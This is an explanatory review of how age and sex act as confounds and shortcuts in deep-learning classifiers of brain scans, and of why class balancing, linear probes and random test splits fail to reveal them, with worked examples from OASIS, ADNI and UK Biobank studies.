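# Age and sex as shortcuts in deep-learning classifiers of brain scans, and the effect of class balancing

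## What do confound, shortcut and class balancing mean for a classifier of brain scans?

A classifier of brain scans is a program that takes an image of a person's brain and returns a label, usually the presence or absence of a disorder such as Alzheimer's disease. Most recent classifiers are neural networks. Their developers collect scans of patients and healthy volunteers ("controls") with known diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its output fits those diagnoses. Training can produce any rule that fits. The look of a brain varies with age and sex, so if the patients are much older than the controls, a network can fit the diagnoses quite well by estimating age and ignoring the disorder. Researchers call the age difference a confound, the age-based rule a shortcut, and the usual remedy class balancing. They use all three terms loosely, especially class balancing,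 and a reader who mistakes one meaning of a term for another can badly misjudge a reported accuracy.

### An age gap in a public collection

The Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS) distributes brain scans free of charge. The fact sheet for its first collection, *Cross-Sectional Data Across the Adult Lifespan* (2007), lists 416 people aged 18 to 96 by decade of age. The 100 people with very mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease are all 60 or older. Of the 316 controls, 218 are younger than 60, including 119 in their twenties.

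Suppose someone labels every person aged 60 or over as a patient and everyone else as healthy, without looking at a scan. The rule catches all 100 patients but mislabels 98 controls, so its accuracy, the share of people it labels correctly, is 318 out of 416, or 76%. Calling everybody healthy gets 316 right. Accuracy is a poor measure when one group is three times the size of the other. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often written AUC) does not have this problem. It is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen control, as *Machine Learning Applications on Neuroimaging for Diagnosis and Prognosis of Epilepsy* (2021) explains. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Ranking the OASIS participants only by decade of age, with ties counting as half, gives 0.85.

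Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DBHiCo*, trained networks on scans from this collection, now called OASIS-1. A ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, reached an AUROC of 0.86, and the best network, their own design, reached 0.91. The ResNet-50 therefore ranked patients about as well as a list of birth decades would have. Its score could come from estimating age or from detecting the disease itself, because brain volume falls in both normal ageing and Alzheimer's disease. Zhang and colleagues discuss the unequal size of the two groups but not their ages.

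Nearly all of the age signal comes from the young controls. Among the 198 participants aged 60 or over, decade of age gives an AUROC of only 0.52. Leaving out the young controls, however, makes the groups differ more by sex. Men make up 41% of the patients and 27% of the remaining controls, compared with 41% and 38% in the full collection.

### The scans, the networks and the scores

Structural MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) shows the anatomy of the brain. *Knowledge-Guided Robust MRI Brain Extraction for Diverse Large-Scale Neuroimaging Studies* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2014) describes the T1-weighted scan as the most frequently used kind. A processed OASIS-1 scan is a block of 176 by 208 by 176 small cubes, each with one brightness value, or more than six million numbers per person.

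Functional MRI takes a series of images that track the level of oxygen in the blood, which changes with the activity of nerve cells. Researchers average this signal within each brain region and then correlate every region with every other. The resulting table is the person's functional connectivity, and it shows how strongly the activity of each pair of regions rises and falls together. Leming and Suckling (2021), in *Deep learning for sex classification in resting-state and task functional brain networks*, used data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They divided the brain into 116 regions, which form 6,670 distinct pairs, and computed one table for each of three frequency bands.

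Either kind of data can go into a convolutional neural network. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, describe the standard design as a feature extractor followed by a predictor. The feature extractor passes many small filters across the scan. Each filter responds to a local pattern, and later layers combine these responses into broader patterns until the whole scan is reduced to a list of numbers, the features. The predictor turns the features into a score for the diagnosis. Training adjusts both parts together, in small steps that reduce the error on the known diagnoses. Older methods first measure fixed quantities, such as the volumes of particular brain regions, and then fit a classifier to them. A convolutional network is not restricted to such quantities, and its training error does not distinguish a feature that tracks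 the disorder from one that tracks age, as long as both help predict the diagnosis.

A large network can memorise its training examples, so researchers keep some people out of training to test it. Leming and Suckling divided their data roughly 4:1:1 into a training set, a validation set for choosing the best version of the network, and a test set for the score they report. Five-fold cross-validation splits the data into five parts and uses each part once as the test set. Either way, the test people come from the same collection as the training people and so have the same age gap. When the groups differ in size, many researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the proportion of patients and the proportion of controls that the classifier labels correctly.

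### When age counts as a confound

In *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017) observed that their field had no precise definition of a confound and proposed one. For a given sample, a confound is a variable that affects the scan and whose association with the target (here, the diagnosis) differs between the sample and the population of interest. The population of interest is the people on whom the classifier is meant to be used.

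Whether age is a confound depends on how its association with the diagnosis in the sample compares with the association in the population where the classifier will be used. Age separates patients from controls sharply in OASIS-1 but hardly at all in a memory clinic, where nearly everyone is elderly, whether or not they have Alzheimer's disease. Age is therefore a confound for a classifier trained on OASIS-1 and used in the clinic. If the same network, trained on the same scans, were used to screen adults of every age, age might barely count as a confound, because Alzheimer's disease is rare in young people there too and much of the association in the sample would hold. Such a classifier would be of little use, since a scan isn't needed to guess that a healthy 25-year-old does not have Alzheimer's disease.

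The choice of participants matters just as much. Controls in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large North American study, are at least 55, whereas some OASIS controls are younger, as *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) points out. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) goes further. Its authors took 990 ADNI images from 159 patients and 990 from 201 controls, and chose the controls by propensity matching: a regression estimates from age and sex how likely each person is to be a patient, and the researchers pick controls whose estimates resemble those of the patients. Age still alters every one of these scans, but it no longer goes with the diagnosis. For a clinic where patients and non-patients are alike in age, it is not a confound. (The study did find a shortcut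 of a different kind, in the software step that removes the skull from the image.)

Rao and colleagues produced the same contrast within a single dataset, with sex as the variable and the score on a short dementia test, the Mini-Mental State Examination, as the target. From 592 ADNI participants they selected 400 among whom sex had no significant association with the score, and treated these as the population of interest. They then drew training samples of 100 people, some in which men tended to score higher and others with no such tendency. Sex is a confound only in the samples where men tended to score higher, although all the samples come from the same 400 people.

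Much of the literature uses a looser definition of "confound". Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022), in *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, checked whether a model could predict a participant's sex or recruitment site from the scan, and whether it could predict alcohol misuse from sex or site alone. Both were possible, so they treated sex and site as confounds. This check is easy to run because it doesn't require specifying where the classifier will be used, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish an association produced by recruitment from one that also exists in the wider population. Rao and colleagues note that other authors use "confound" for any uninteresting variable that affects the image, whether or not it is related to the diagnosis. The better word for such a variable is "covariate", which means a recorded variable other than the scan and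 the diagnosis, such as age, sex, head size or head motion.

On a strict reading of the definition, age can be a confound even in a training sample whose patients and controls have the same ages. This happens when the disorder is more common in old people in the population of interest, because the sample then doesn't represent that population. Rao and colleagues set this case aside and concentrate on populations in which the confound and the target are independent.

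### From confound to shortcut

Whether age is a confound depends on the sample and its intended use, but whether it is a shortcut depends on what a particular trained network does. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that scores well on the usual test data but fails when conditions become harder, as they often do in real use. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the layout changed. It had used position instead of shape, and nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over position.

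An ordinary test set cannot reveal such a rule. Researchers usually split their data at random, so the test set contains the same regularities as the training set. For the same reason, Rao and colleagues reject cross-validation for judging methods of handling confounds, and insist on a test sample that represents the population of interest.

For a classifier of brain scans, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data and that the network uses in place of signs of the disorder. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. In the age shortcut, the network recognises an old-looking brain instead of a token, and uses the proportion of patients among older participants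 instead of the hospital's pneumonia rate. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) built training sets for Alzheimer's classification with deliberate imbalances in sex and in race, and concluded that both can also lead to shortcut learning.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists "confounders" and "spurious correlations" among other names for shortcut learning, but it is useful to distinguish a confound from a shortcut. A confounded sample makes a shortcut available to a network, and an experiment is needed to find out whether the network uses it.

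Such experiments are hard to interpret when a disorder changes the body in the same direction as ageing does. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, gives the example of glaucoma, which changes the optic disc of the eye, as ageing also does. If deleting the information about age from a network's features makes the diagnosis less accurate, the network may have been using age as a stand-in for disease, or the deletion may also have removed real signs of glaucoma, which Sharma calls overlap. A shortcut requires age or sex to predict the diagnosis in the sample, while overlap persists even where patients and controls have the same ages. Sharma worked with eye photographs and chest X-rays, but the question also arises for brains, because Zhao and colleagues mention HIV infection as a disease that speeds up the ageing of the brain.

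### Three practices under the name of balancing

Consider an invented study with 1,000 patients and 1,000 controls.

| | Over 65 | 65 or under | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Controls | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Age alone is enough to classify 80% of the people in this dataset correctly, though many researchers would call the dataset balanced. A rule that labels everyone over 65 as a patient, and everyone else as a control, is right about 800 patients and 800 controls, or 1,600 of 2,000 people.

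Class balancing, in the sense of label-count balancing, means making the two classes equal in number. This is meant to stop a network from favouring the larger class. Researchers do it by discarding people from that class, copying or altering scans from the smaller one, or giving the smaller one more weight in training. For example, *Four-Stage Alzheimer's Disease Classification from MRI Using Topological Feature Extraction* (2026) draws on OASIS-1 and uses 5,000 samples without dementia, 5,000 with very mild dementia, 5,002 with mild dementia and 488 with moderate dementia. Three of the four classes are almost the same size, but the counts give no information about people's ages.

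Balancing label counts cannot remove an age difference between classes, because it treats all members of a class alike, whatever their age. If the invented study had begun with 4,000 controls, 800 of them over 65, a random draw of 1,000 would still contain about 200 over 65. Balancing can even make a rule based on age alone more accurate. If the OASIS-1 controls are cut at random from 316 to 100, about 69 of the remaining controls will be under 60, and the accuracy of calling everyone aged 60 or over a patient rises from 76% to about 84%.

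Zhao and colleagues found this problem in a study of 122 patients with HIV, aged 51 on average, and 223 controls, aged 45 on average. They balanced the classes during training by adding altered copies of scans, then tested a standard convolutional network on a subset in which patients and controls had the same age distribution. The network recognised 66% of the older patients but only 36% of the younger ones.

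Other papers use "balance" to mean that each demographic group is equally represented in the whole dataset. *Unveiling Fairness Biases in Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2023) sorted the 256 women and 160 men of OASIS-1 into six groups by age and sex, then sampled 27 people from each, which left 162.

*Unveiling Fairness Biases in Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* tested whether image-reconstruction software works equally well for all six groups, so diagnosis played no part in the sampling. *A Study of Demographic Bias in CNN-based Brain MR Segmentation* (2022) recommends balancing sex and race in this sense for networks that outline brain regions. *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (2022) examines the same question for Alzheimer's classifiers by varying the ratio of men to women in the training set and comparing the results for male and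 female test subjects.

Equal representation of age groups or sexes does not remove a shortcut either, though it is a reasonable aim. The invented study has 1,000 people over 65 and 1,000 aged 65 or younger, and the age rule still scores 80%. Likewise, a dataset can be half female and half male while sex predicts the diagnosis correctly for 80% of people.

Covariate matching breaks the link between covariate and class by selecting patients and controls so that age, sex or other covariates have the same distribution in both classes. Leming and Suckling call this class balancing, a term others use for equal counts. The label in their study was sex, and the covariates were age, head size and three measures of head motion. Their algorithm sorts each covariate into bins and keeps a man only if it can find a woman in the same bin on every covariate, and vice versa. It increases the number of bins,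 which makes the matches closer, until a statistical test no longer detects a difference between the sexes on any covariate. Men with large heads and women with small ones are excluded most often. Rane and colleagues call the same idea counterbalancing. In the invented study, taking 200 people from each of the four cells would reduce the age rule's accuracy to 50% but exclude 1,200 of the 2,000 participants.

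## Can a network read age and sex from a scan, and do disorder classifiers use them?

A network can use a patient's age or sex as a shortcut only if it can infer them from the scan. Networks can infer both from brain scans, especially sex, even though a person looking at a scan can seldom tell whether it belongs to a man or a woman. It is harder to find out whether a network trained to recognise a disorder relies on this information. Researchers often find that a classifier's internal features encode sex, but this does not show that the classifier uses sex to make its diagnosis.

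### How legible age and sex are

Juglan, Ligero and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable and explainable deep learning for brain MRI*, trained three kinds of network to estimate sex and age from structural scans. SFCN is a compact convolutional network with a strong record in estimating age. DenseNet121 is a deeper convolutional network in which every layer receives the output of all earlier layers. The Swin Transformer cuts the scan into patches and learns which patches to compare. The team trained the networks on scans of 34,918 participants aged 40 to 71 from three of UK Biobank's four imaging centres. They then tested them on scans from the fourth centre, Newcastle, and from people of similar ages in three outside collections. The age error in the table is the average difference between estimated and true age, in years.

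| Test set | People | Sex AUROC, SFCN | Sex AUROC, DenseNet | Sex AUROC, Swin | Age error, SFCN | Age error, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, Newcastle | 12,472 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Dallas Lifespan Brain Study | 132 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 5.0 | 7.3 |
| Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative (healthy controls) | 108 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 5.1 | 6.2 |
| IXI | 319 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 5.8 | 7.3 |

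All three networks predicted sex almost perfectly at Newcastle, but age was harder. The DenseNet's age estimates had almost no correlation with true age (0.02 at Newcastle), and its error of 6.3 years was about what guessing the average age every time would give. The SFCN's error of 2.7 years is very good by comparison. In IXI, though, the SFCN's error was only a year and a half smaller than the DenseNet's.

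Newcastle was an easy test because UK Biobank uses the same scanner model and imaging protocol at all its sites. The outside scans came from other machines, and Juglan and colleagues processed them with their own software steps, not UK Biobank's. The SFCN's fall from 1.00 to between 0.85 and 0.91 could be due to differences in the scanners, the processing or the people. The outside collections are also small, and the 0.85, based on 108 people, has a confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.92.

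Performance within a single collection matters most for shortcuts, because a disorder classifier learns its cues from its own training scans. Few disorder classifiers train on 35,000 people, but networks can learn to read sex from far fewer. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, networks trained on about 1,300 people from ADNI reached F1 scores for sex between 0.87 and 0.93. F1 combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive calls that are right; 1 is perfect. ResNet50 networks trained on two other collections, OASIS-3 and the Human Connectome Project, a study of healthy young adults, scored between 0.91 and 0.94.

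### Head size, anatomy and contrast

Classifiers can identify sex partly from brain size. Male brains are typically 8 to 12% larger than female brains, according to *Machine learning or morphometric scaling?* (Sapuan, Jamaludin and colleagues, 2026), a review of 35 studies of sex classification in healthy people. Reported accuracies on T1-weighted scans ranged from 56% to 98%, but only a minority of the high-scoring studies corrected for head size or tested on data from other scanners. In one of the reviewed studies, a classifier given uncorrected grey-matter volumes was 90% accurate, but the sex differences it relied on shrank considerably once the researchers controlled for head size. Classifiers given only measures of asymmetry between the brain's two halves, which carry little information about overall size, were 62 to 64% accurate.

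Sapuan and colleagues doubt that current methods can show whether machine learning has found anything distinctively male or female in how the brain is organised. The answer hardly matters for whether a disorder classifier can use sex as a shortcut, because if most of the patients in its training set are men, a large head predicts the diagnosis as well as any subtler sign of sex would. It matters more for the choice of remedy, since scaling every brain to the same size would be enough if size were the whole cue.

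A scan's contrast, meaning the brightness of each tissue relative to the others, depends on the scanner and its settings. A hospital that scans mostly men may also have its own settings, so contrast could help a network predict sex. *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI* (Avci, Achara and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the effects of contrast and anatomy using two existing models. One turns a scan into an image that keeps the brain's shape and suppresses scanner-dependent brightness, and the other turns it into 512 numbers that mainly describe how the machine took it. The researchers then trained separate demographic predictors on the raw scans, the anatomy images and the contrast numbers.

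Nearly all of the information about sex was in the anatomy. Across OASIS-3, ADNI and the Human Connectome Project, balanced accuracy for predicting sex was 0.92 to 0.95 from raw scans, 0.93 to 0.96 from anatomy images and 0.71 to 0.81 from the contrast numbers, where guessing would score 0.5. When Avci and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on another, the contrast predictor fell to between 0.50 and 0.59 in five of the six pairings. The anatomy predictor usually scored higher in these tests than the one trained on raw scans. For example, when both were trained on ADNI and tested on the Human Connectome Project, the anatomy predictor scored 0.81 and the raw-scan predictor 0.62.

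Avci and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is incomplete. The contrast numbers still accounted for 80% of the variation in head size among 500 people. Much of this probably reflects which people went to which scanner, since the recorded machine settings alone accounted for 74%. The contrast predictor was also a smaller network than the one used for images, which may have lowered its scores.

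The error in predicting age was only 2.7 years in the Human Connectome Project, but its participants are all between about 23 and 36, and guessing the average age for everyone would give an error of roughly 3 years. A network trained on these young adults was off by 42 years when tested on ADNI, where the average age is 75, evidently because it still predicted an age of about 30 for everyone. In OASIS-3 and ADNI, where ages vary more, the errors were 5.2 and 4.5 years from raw scans and nearly the same from anatomy images.

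Evening out brightness between scanners, a common preparatory step, will therefore leave most of the information about age and sex in place. Avci and colleagues add that finding this information does not by itself mean that clinical predictions are harmfully biased.

### Information that a network holds but does not use

A network encodes sex if someone can recover the patient's sex from its features. It uses sex if its diagnosis would change when the information about sex changed. The arithmetic of the last layer shows how the two can come apart. In a typical classifier, the predictor takes the list of features, *h*, and computes a score

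score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

which means multiplying each feature by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. To test for encoding, researchers freeze the feature extractor and train a fresh set of weights, *v*, to predict sex from the same *h*. This is a linear probe. The diagnosis, however, still depends on *w*. If *d* is the average difference between the features of men and women with the same disease status, sex shifts the average diagnostic score by *w* · *d*. That product can be zero even when the probe is perfect, because *v* may put its weight on features that *w* ignores.

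A dementia classifier may encode sex for a good reason. The hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, tends to be larger in larger heads, so a classifier needs to account for head size to judge whether a hippocampus is abnormally small. One of the two models in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* was a simple regression whose inputs included head size and hippocampal volume. A network that learned the same correction would carry head size in its features, and with it a good deal of information about sex, but its diagnoses might well depend less on sex as a result.

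In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues trained an SFCN to recognise Parkinson's disease from 1,478 structural scans and tested it on another 402, where it was right 74% of the time. Of the 1,880 scans, 867 were from patients and 1,013 from healthy people, and they were taken at 41 centres on 19 models of scanner. The team then applied linear probes, freezing every layer but the last and training new last layers to predict sex, scanner model and centre. These were right 75%, 79% and 71% of the time, respectively, although the network had not been given any of this information when it learned to recognise Parkinson's disease.

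The probe's 75% accuracy for sex is only about 10 points better than answering "man" every time, which would score 65% because men made up 262 of the 402 people in the test set. It recognised 92% of the men but only 45% of the women, a balanced accuracy of about 69%. Head size probably contributed little, because Souza and colleagues had fitted every scan to a common template with a transformation that can stretch or shrink the whole brain. The results for centre and scanner are much further above chance, though the correct answers for centre came from only about 20 of the 41 centres.

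There is also no sign that the diagnosis depended on sex. Parkinson's disease was equally common among the 1,177 men and the 703 women in the database, at 46%, so knowing a person's sex did not help predict the diagnosis. Souza and colleagues found no significant association between sex and diagnosis (p = 0.68) and concluded that sex played no part in linking the true diagnosis to the predicted one. The network still encoded sex, presumably because features that describe the shape of a brain differ between men and women whatever the features are used for.

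Centre and scanner are more worrying because they were associated with the diagnosis. OASIS, for instance, contributed only healthy people. Souza and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the association between two variables passes through a third. The part of the association between true and predicted diagnosis that passed through centre was about as large as the part that did not (1.50 against 1.49). The part that passed through scanner was smaller than the part that did not (0.73 against 2.00). They took this as support for the network relying partly on centre and scanner.

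However, the analysis used the probe's guess of the centre, which was based on the same features as the diagnosis. Those features presumably also carry signs of Parkinson's disease, so a scan that looks healthy could lead the probe to guess a centre that supplied only healthy people. Some of the effect that appeared to pass through the centre may have come from the disease itself.

The classifier could also have used the scanning centre as a shortcut. In a companion study of the same 1,880 scans, *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023) trained networks to identify the centre. The networks reached 85% accuracy, both before and after the researchers evened out the brightness of the scans. But a classifier may ignore a cue even when the cue is available and a probe can detect it. Showing that the classifier uses the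 cue takes an intervention, such as altering only the apparent age or sex in a scan and checking whether the diagnosis changes, or changing how strongly the cue is linked to the diagnosis in the training data.

### Rewarding the shortcut, then reversing it

The main experiment in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* varied the relationship between sex and diagnosis in the data used to train classifiers to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people in ADNI. In the baseline version, the four combinations of sex and diagnosis appeared in about the same proportions in the training and test sets. In the biased version, most training examples paired one sex with Alzheimer's disease and the other with health, and the test set reversed the pairing. For example, if the training set was mostly men with Alzheimer's disease and healthy women, the test set was mostly women with Alzheimer's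 disease and healthy men.

Suppose that nine in ten people in the training set fit the rule "men are patients, women are healthy" and nine in ten in the test set break it. A network that used only that rule would fall from 90% accuracy to 10%, while the accuracy of one that ignored sex would barely change. The researchers kept the overall ratio of patients to healthy people the same in the baseline and biased versions, so that ratio could not explain a difference in score. They decided when to stop training by checking the network on a tenth of the training data. In the biased version this tenth had the same bias, so the check could not reveal the shortcut.

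They built two sex-biased datasets and one race-biased dataset, and trained a pretrained ResNet50 and a Swin Transformer with no pretraining on each. Performance dropped markedly on both sex-biased datasets. F1 scores fell more steeply for Alzheimer's disease than for healthy people. Accuracy generally rose for groups that were plentiful in the training data and fell for groups that were scarce. The rise suggests that the biased data did more than teach the networks less about the disease, which should have lowered accuracy for every group.

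Another possible explanation is that a network trained on scans of hardly any women with Alzheimer's disease has not learned how the disease looks in women. It could then miss the disease without treating female sex as a sign of health. The researchers raised this possibility for one case, the Swin Transformer's poor results on Black patients.

To look for more direct evidence that the biased networks relied on sex, the researchers compared the brain regions that most influenced different networks. They used Grad-CAM, a standard method that produces a heat map of the areas of a scan that contributed most to a network's output, on the biased diagnostic network, the baseline diagnostic network and a network trained to recognise sex or race. They laid each heat map over an atlas of named brain regions, ranked the regions by average heat, and averaged the ranks over the people in the test set.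 Subtracting the baseline ranks from the biased network's ranks showed how the bias had changed each region's influence, and subtracting them from the sex network's ranks showed which regions matter more for recognising sex than for an ordinary diagnosis. If the biased network relied on sex, the two sets of differences should be similar.

| Experiment | Rank correlation, ResNet50 | Rank correlation, Swin Transformer |
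|---|---|---|
| Sex, dataset 1 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Sex, dataset 2 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Race | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The correlations for sex are weaker evidence than they look, because both sets of differences subtract the same baseline. Any region that the baseline network happened to rank unusually high or low pushes both differences in the same direction, so the correlation would be about 0.5 even if the three rankings were unrelated. The values of 0.59, 0.66 and 0.67 are not far above that. All the values in the table except 0.08 are statistically significant by the usual test, but that test doesn't account for the shared baseline.

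The researchers ran a further test that allowed for the shared baseline. The results for dataset 1 passed with both networks, while those for dataset 2 failed with both. The race experiment passed with the Swin Transformer despite a correlation of 0.08, which is hard to explain. The heat maps were also less stable for the Swin Transformer than for the ResNet50. The value of 0.85 is good evidence that the bias shifted the ResNet50 towards regions that reveal sex, but the other results are suggestive at best.

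The weaker race result provides little evidence about whether classifiers use race as a shortcut. The networks could read race from ADNI scans, though less reliably for Black participants (F1 of 0.77 to 0.81) than for White ones (0.98). But ADNI had only 85 Black participants, so the race experiment used a milder imbalance and had no second race-biased dataset.

### The same sex signal in a biased and a balanced network

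Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* and repeated the sex experiment with a more extreme bias. Their training sets, again from ADNI, contained several scans of most participants.

| Training set | Healthy women | Healthy men | Women with Alzheimer's | Men with Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
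| More balanced | 433 scans (86 people) | 449 (88) | 182 (57) | 225 (72) |
| Biased | 859 scans (174 people) | 21 (4) | 8 (2) | 459 (140) |

Calling every man a patient and every woman healthy would be right for 98% of the scans in the biased training set and 51% in the more balanced one. Both networks were tested on the same set of scans, in which men and women were equally common within each diagnosis. The earlier design used separate test sets for the baseline and biased networks, so differences between the people in those sets could have caused some of the change in score. On the shared test set, the biased network's lowest score among the four combinations of sex and diagnosis was below the balanced network's lowest. That score rose as Achara and colleagues added more female patients and healthy men to the training set, so reliance on sex seems to be a matter of degree.

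They also improved the comparison of heat maps by using regression, instead of subtraction, to remove the part of each network's ranking that the baseline network's ranks could predict. This avoids the correlation of 0.5 that subtraction builds in. The remaining parts of the biased network's and the sex network's rankings correlated at 0.89.

Next they applied a linear probe for sex to the features of both diagnostic networks. The probe's AUROC was 0.79 for the biased network and 0.76 for the balanced one. The probe alone would therefore have made the two networks look about equally suspect, although sex was almost a substitute for the diagnosis only in the biased network's training data. The results were similar for chest X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.92 for a biased ResNet50 and 0.91 for a balanced one.

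Achara and colleagues also removed from the features the single direction along which the probe separated men from women. This hardly changed the diagnoses of either network, so it was no more informative than the probe. They suspect that the biased network's reliance on sex is spread over many features and that one direction cannot capture it. Therefore, neither a successful probe nor the removal of a direction without effect establishes whether a network uses sex.

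### Ordinary samples, and the missing experiment on age

In both studies the researchers introduced the bias deliberately. Their results show that a network will learn a sex shortcut when sex predicts diagnosis strongly enough in the training data, but not how often this happens in classifiers trained on data as collected. The usual imbalance is much smaller. Among the 983 ADNI participants with Alzheimer's disease or normal cognition in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, men made up 54% of the patients and 44% of the healthy people. Sex alone would give an AUROC of about 0.55 there, so a network would gain little from using it.

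*Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* also reports an experiment that varied the share of women in the training set from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. Each set had 379 people, 34% of them patients. A network trained only on women cannot learn that being a woman predicts anything, so the experiment tests whether under-representation does harm and provides little evidence about shortcuts. The mix did not affect the simple regression model. The convolutional network tended to do better on both sexes when trained on more women, but the statistically significant trends all came from a harder task, predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would go on to develop Alzheimer's disease.

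A parallel experiment varied the share of younger people in the training set. As that share grew, performance improved on younger test subjects and tended to decline on older ones, but most of these trends were not significant. Here too, the researchers did not link age to the diagnosis.

Achara and colleagues deliberately linked sex to the diagnosis in training and reversed the link at test. No study of brain scans appears to have done the same for age. The closest evidence comes from the HIV classifier of Zhao and colleagues, which missed younger patients far more often than older ones. The age gap in its training data arose from recruitment, not by design, and HIV itself ages the brain, so the result combines a possible age shortcut with a real overlap between the effects of HIV and aging.

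Age could well behave differently from sex as a shortcut. Networks estimate age less precisely, with errors of about three to six years, so they should be most likely to use it where the groups' ages are decades apart, as in OASIS-1. In the ADNI data of *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, people who had Alzheimer's disease or went on to develop it averaged 75 years and everyone else 73. Classifying those people by age alone would give an AUROC of only about 0.58, even if the network estimated age perfectly.

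A reversed test would also be harder to interpret for age than for sex. The test set would be mostly young patients and old healthy people. Old healthy brains have shrunk somewhat, so even a network that had learned only the signs of Alzheimer's disease would do worse on them. A drop in a network's score would therefore point to a shortcut only if a network trained on age-matched groups did clearly better on the same people.

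## How much reported accuracy comes from age and sex, and why is it lost on new data?

The accuracy that a network gains from an age or sex shortcut depends on how strongly age or sex correlates with diagnosis in the people it is tested on. If the correlation is weaker in the new data, the network loses accuracy, and if it is reversed, the network can do worse than guessing. Arithmetic on the invented study of 1,000 patients and 1,000 controls shows how large the loss can be.

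### Taking the age rule to new people

In that study, a classifier that calls everyone over 65 a patient and everyone else healthy is right 80% of the time. Suppose a second hospital tries this classifier on equal numbers of patients and controls. Its accuracy there is the average of the share of patients who are over 65 and the share of controls who are not. If the second hospital has the same age gap as the first, the accuracy is 80% again. If patients and controls have the same ages, and a share *s* of each group is over 65, the accuracy is

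(*s* + (1 − *s*)) / 2 = 50%,

whatever *s* is. In a memory clinic where nine in ten people in both groups are over 65, the classifier calls nine in ten people patients and is right half the time. If 20% of the patients and 80% of the controls are over 65, the accuracy is 20%. This could happen in a study that compares patients with early-onset disease with retired volunteers.

Most networks will also have learned some real sign of the disease, but this may not help much. Suppose that 70% of patients and 30% of controls have a small hippocampus, whatever their age. A classifier that used only this sign would be right 70% of the time in any hospital. But a classifier that combined it with age to best fit the original study would give everyone the same label as the age rule. Among people over 65 with a normal hippocampus, that study has 240 patients and 140 controls, so the best guess is still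 "patient". Among people of 65 or under with a small hippocampus, it has 140 patients and 240 controls, so the best guess is still "control".

| Cue used | Same age gap | No age gap | Reversed age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Hippocampus | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Both, combined to fit the original study | 80% | 50% | 20% |

The hippocampus changes how confident the combined classifier is, which affects its AUROC. In the original study, the combined classifier's AUROC is 0.86, compared with 0.80 for age alone. When patients and controls have the same ages, the combined classifier's AUROC falls to 0.60, below the 0.70 that the hippocampus would give by itself.

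The example also shows why it is hard to say how much of a reported accuracy comes from age. Age could be credited with the full 80%, since age alone would reach it, or with only the 10 points that depend on having age available, since a classifier that ignored age would still reach 70%. The drop from 80% to 50% is a third quantity, the accuracy this particular classifier loses when the age gap disappears. A better-trained classifier would not have to lose as much.

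### Why the usual test does not reveal the problem

As in the stars and moons example, test people drawn at random from the same collection have the same age gap as the training people. A network that has learned only the age rule therefore still scores about 80% on them.

An extreme case comes from chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) describes a classifier that received only properties of the image file, such as its dimensions, size and compression settings, and not the image itself. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation on the training images, but 0.496, which is chance level, on the separate test set that the collection's creators supplied. Evidently, the file properties that distinguished sick from healthy children in the training images did not do so in the test set.

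*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* uses a more informative design, which matches the three columns of the table above. It tests each network on an ordinary test set, on one where the confound and the label are unrelated, and on one where 95% of the images show combinations of confound and label that were rare in training. A network that relied entirely on the confound would be right about 5% of the time on the last set.

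### Alzheimer's disease in hospital scans

In *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, Leming, Das and Im (2023) tested deep networks on routine scans with and without an age gap. They trained on 17,076 scans taken at Massachusetts General Hospital before 2019. The 18,914 test scans came from the same hospital in later years, from Brigham and Women's Hospital, and from other hospitals whose scans patients had brought with them. They counted people as having Alzheimer's disease if their records listed one of four dementia drugs or a diagnosis code.

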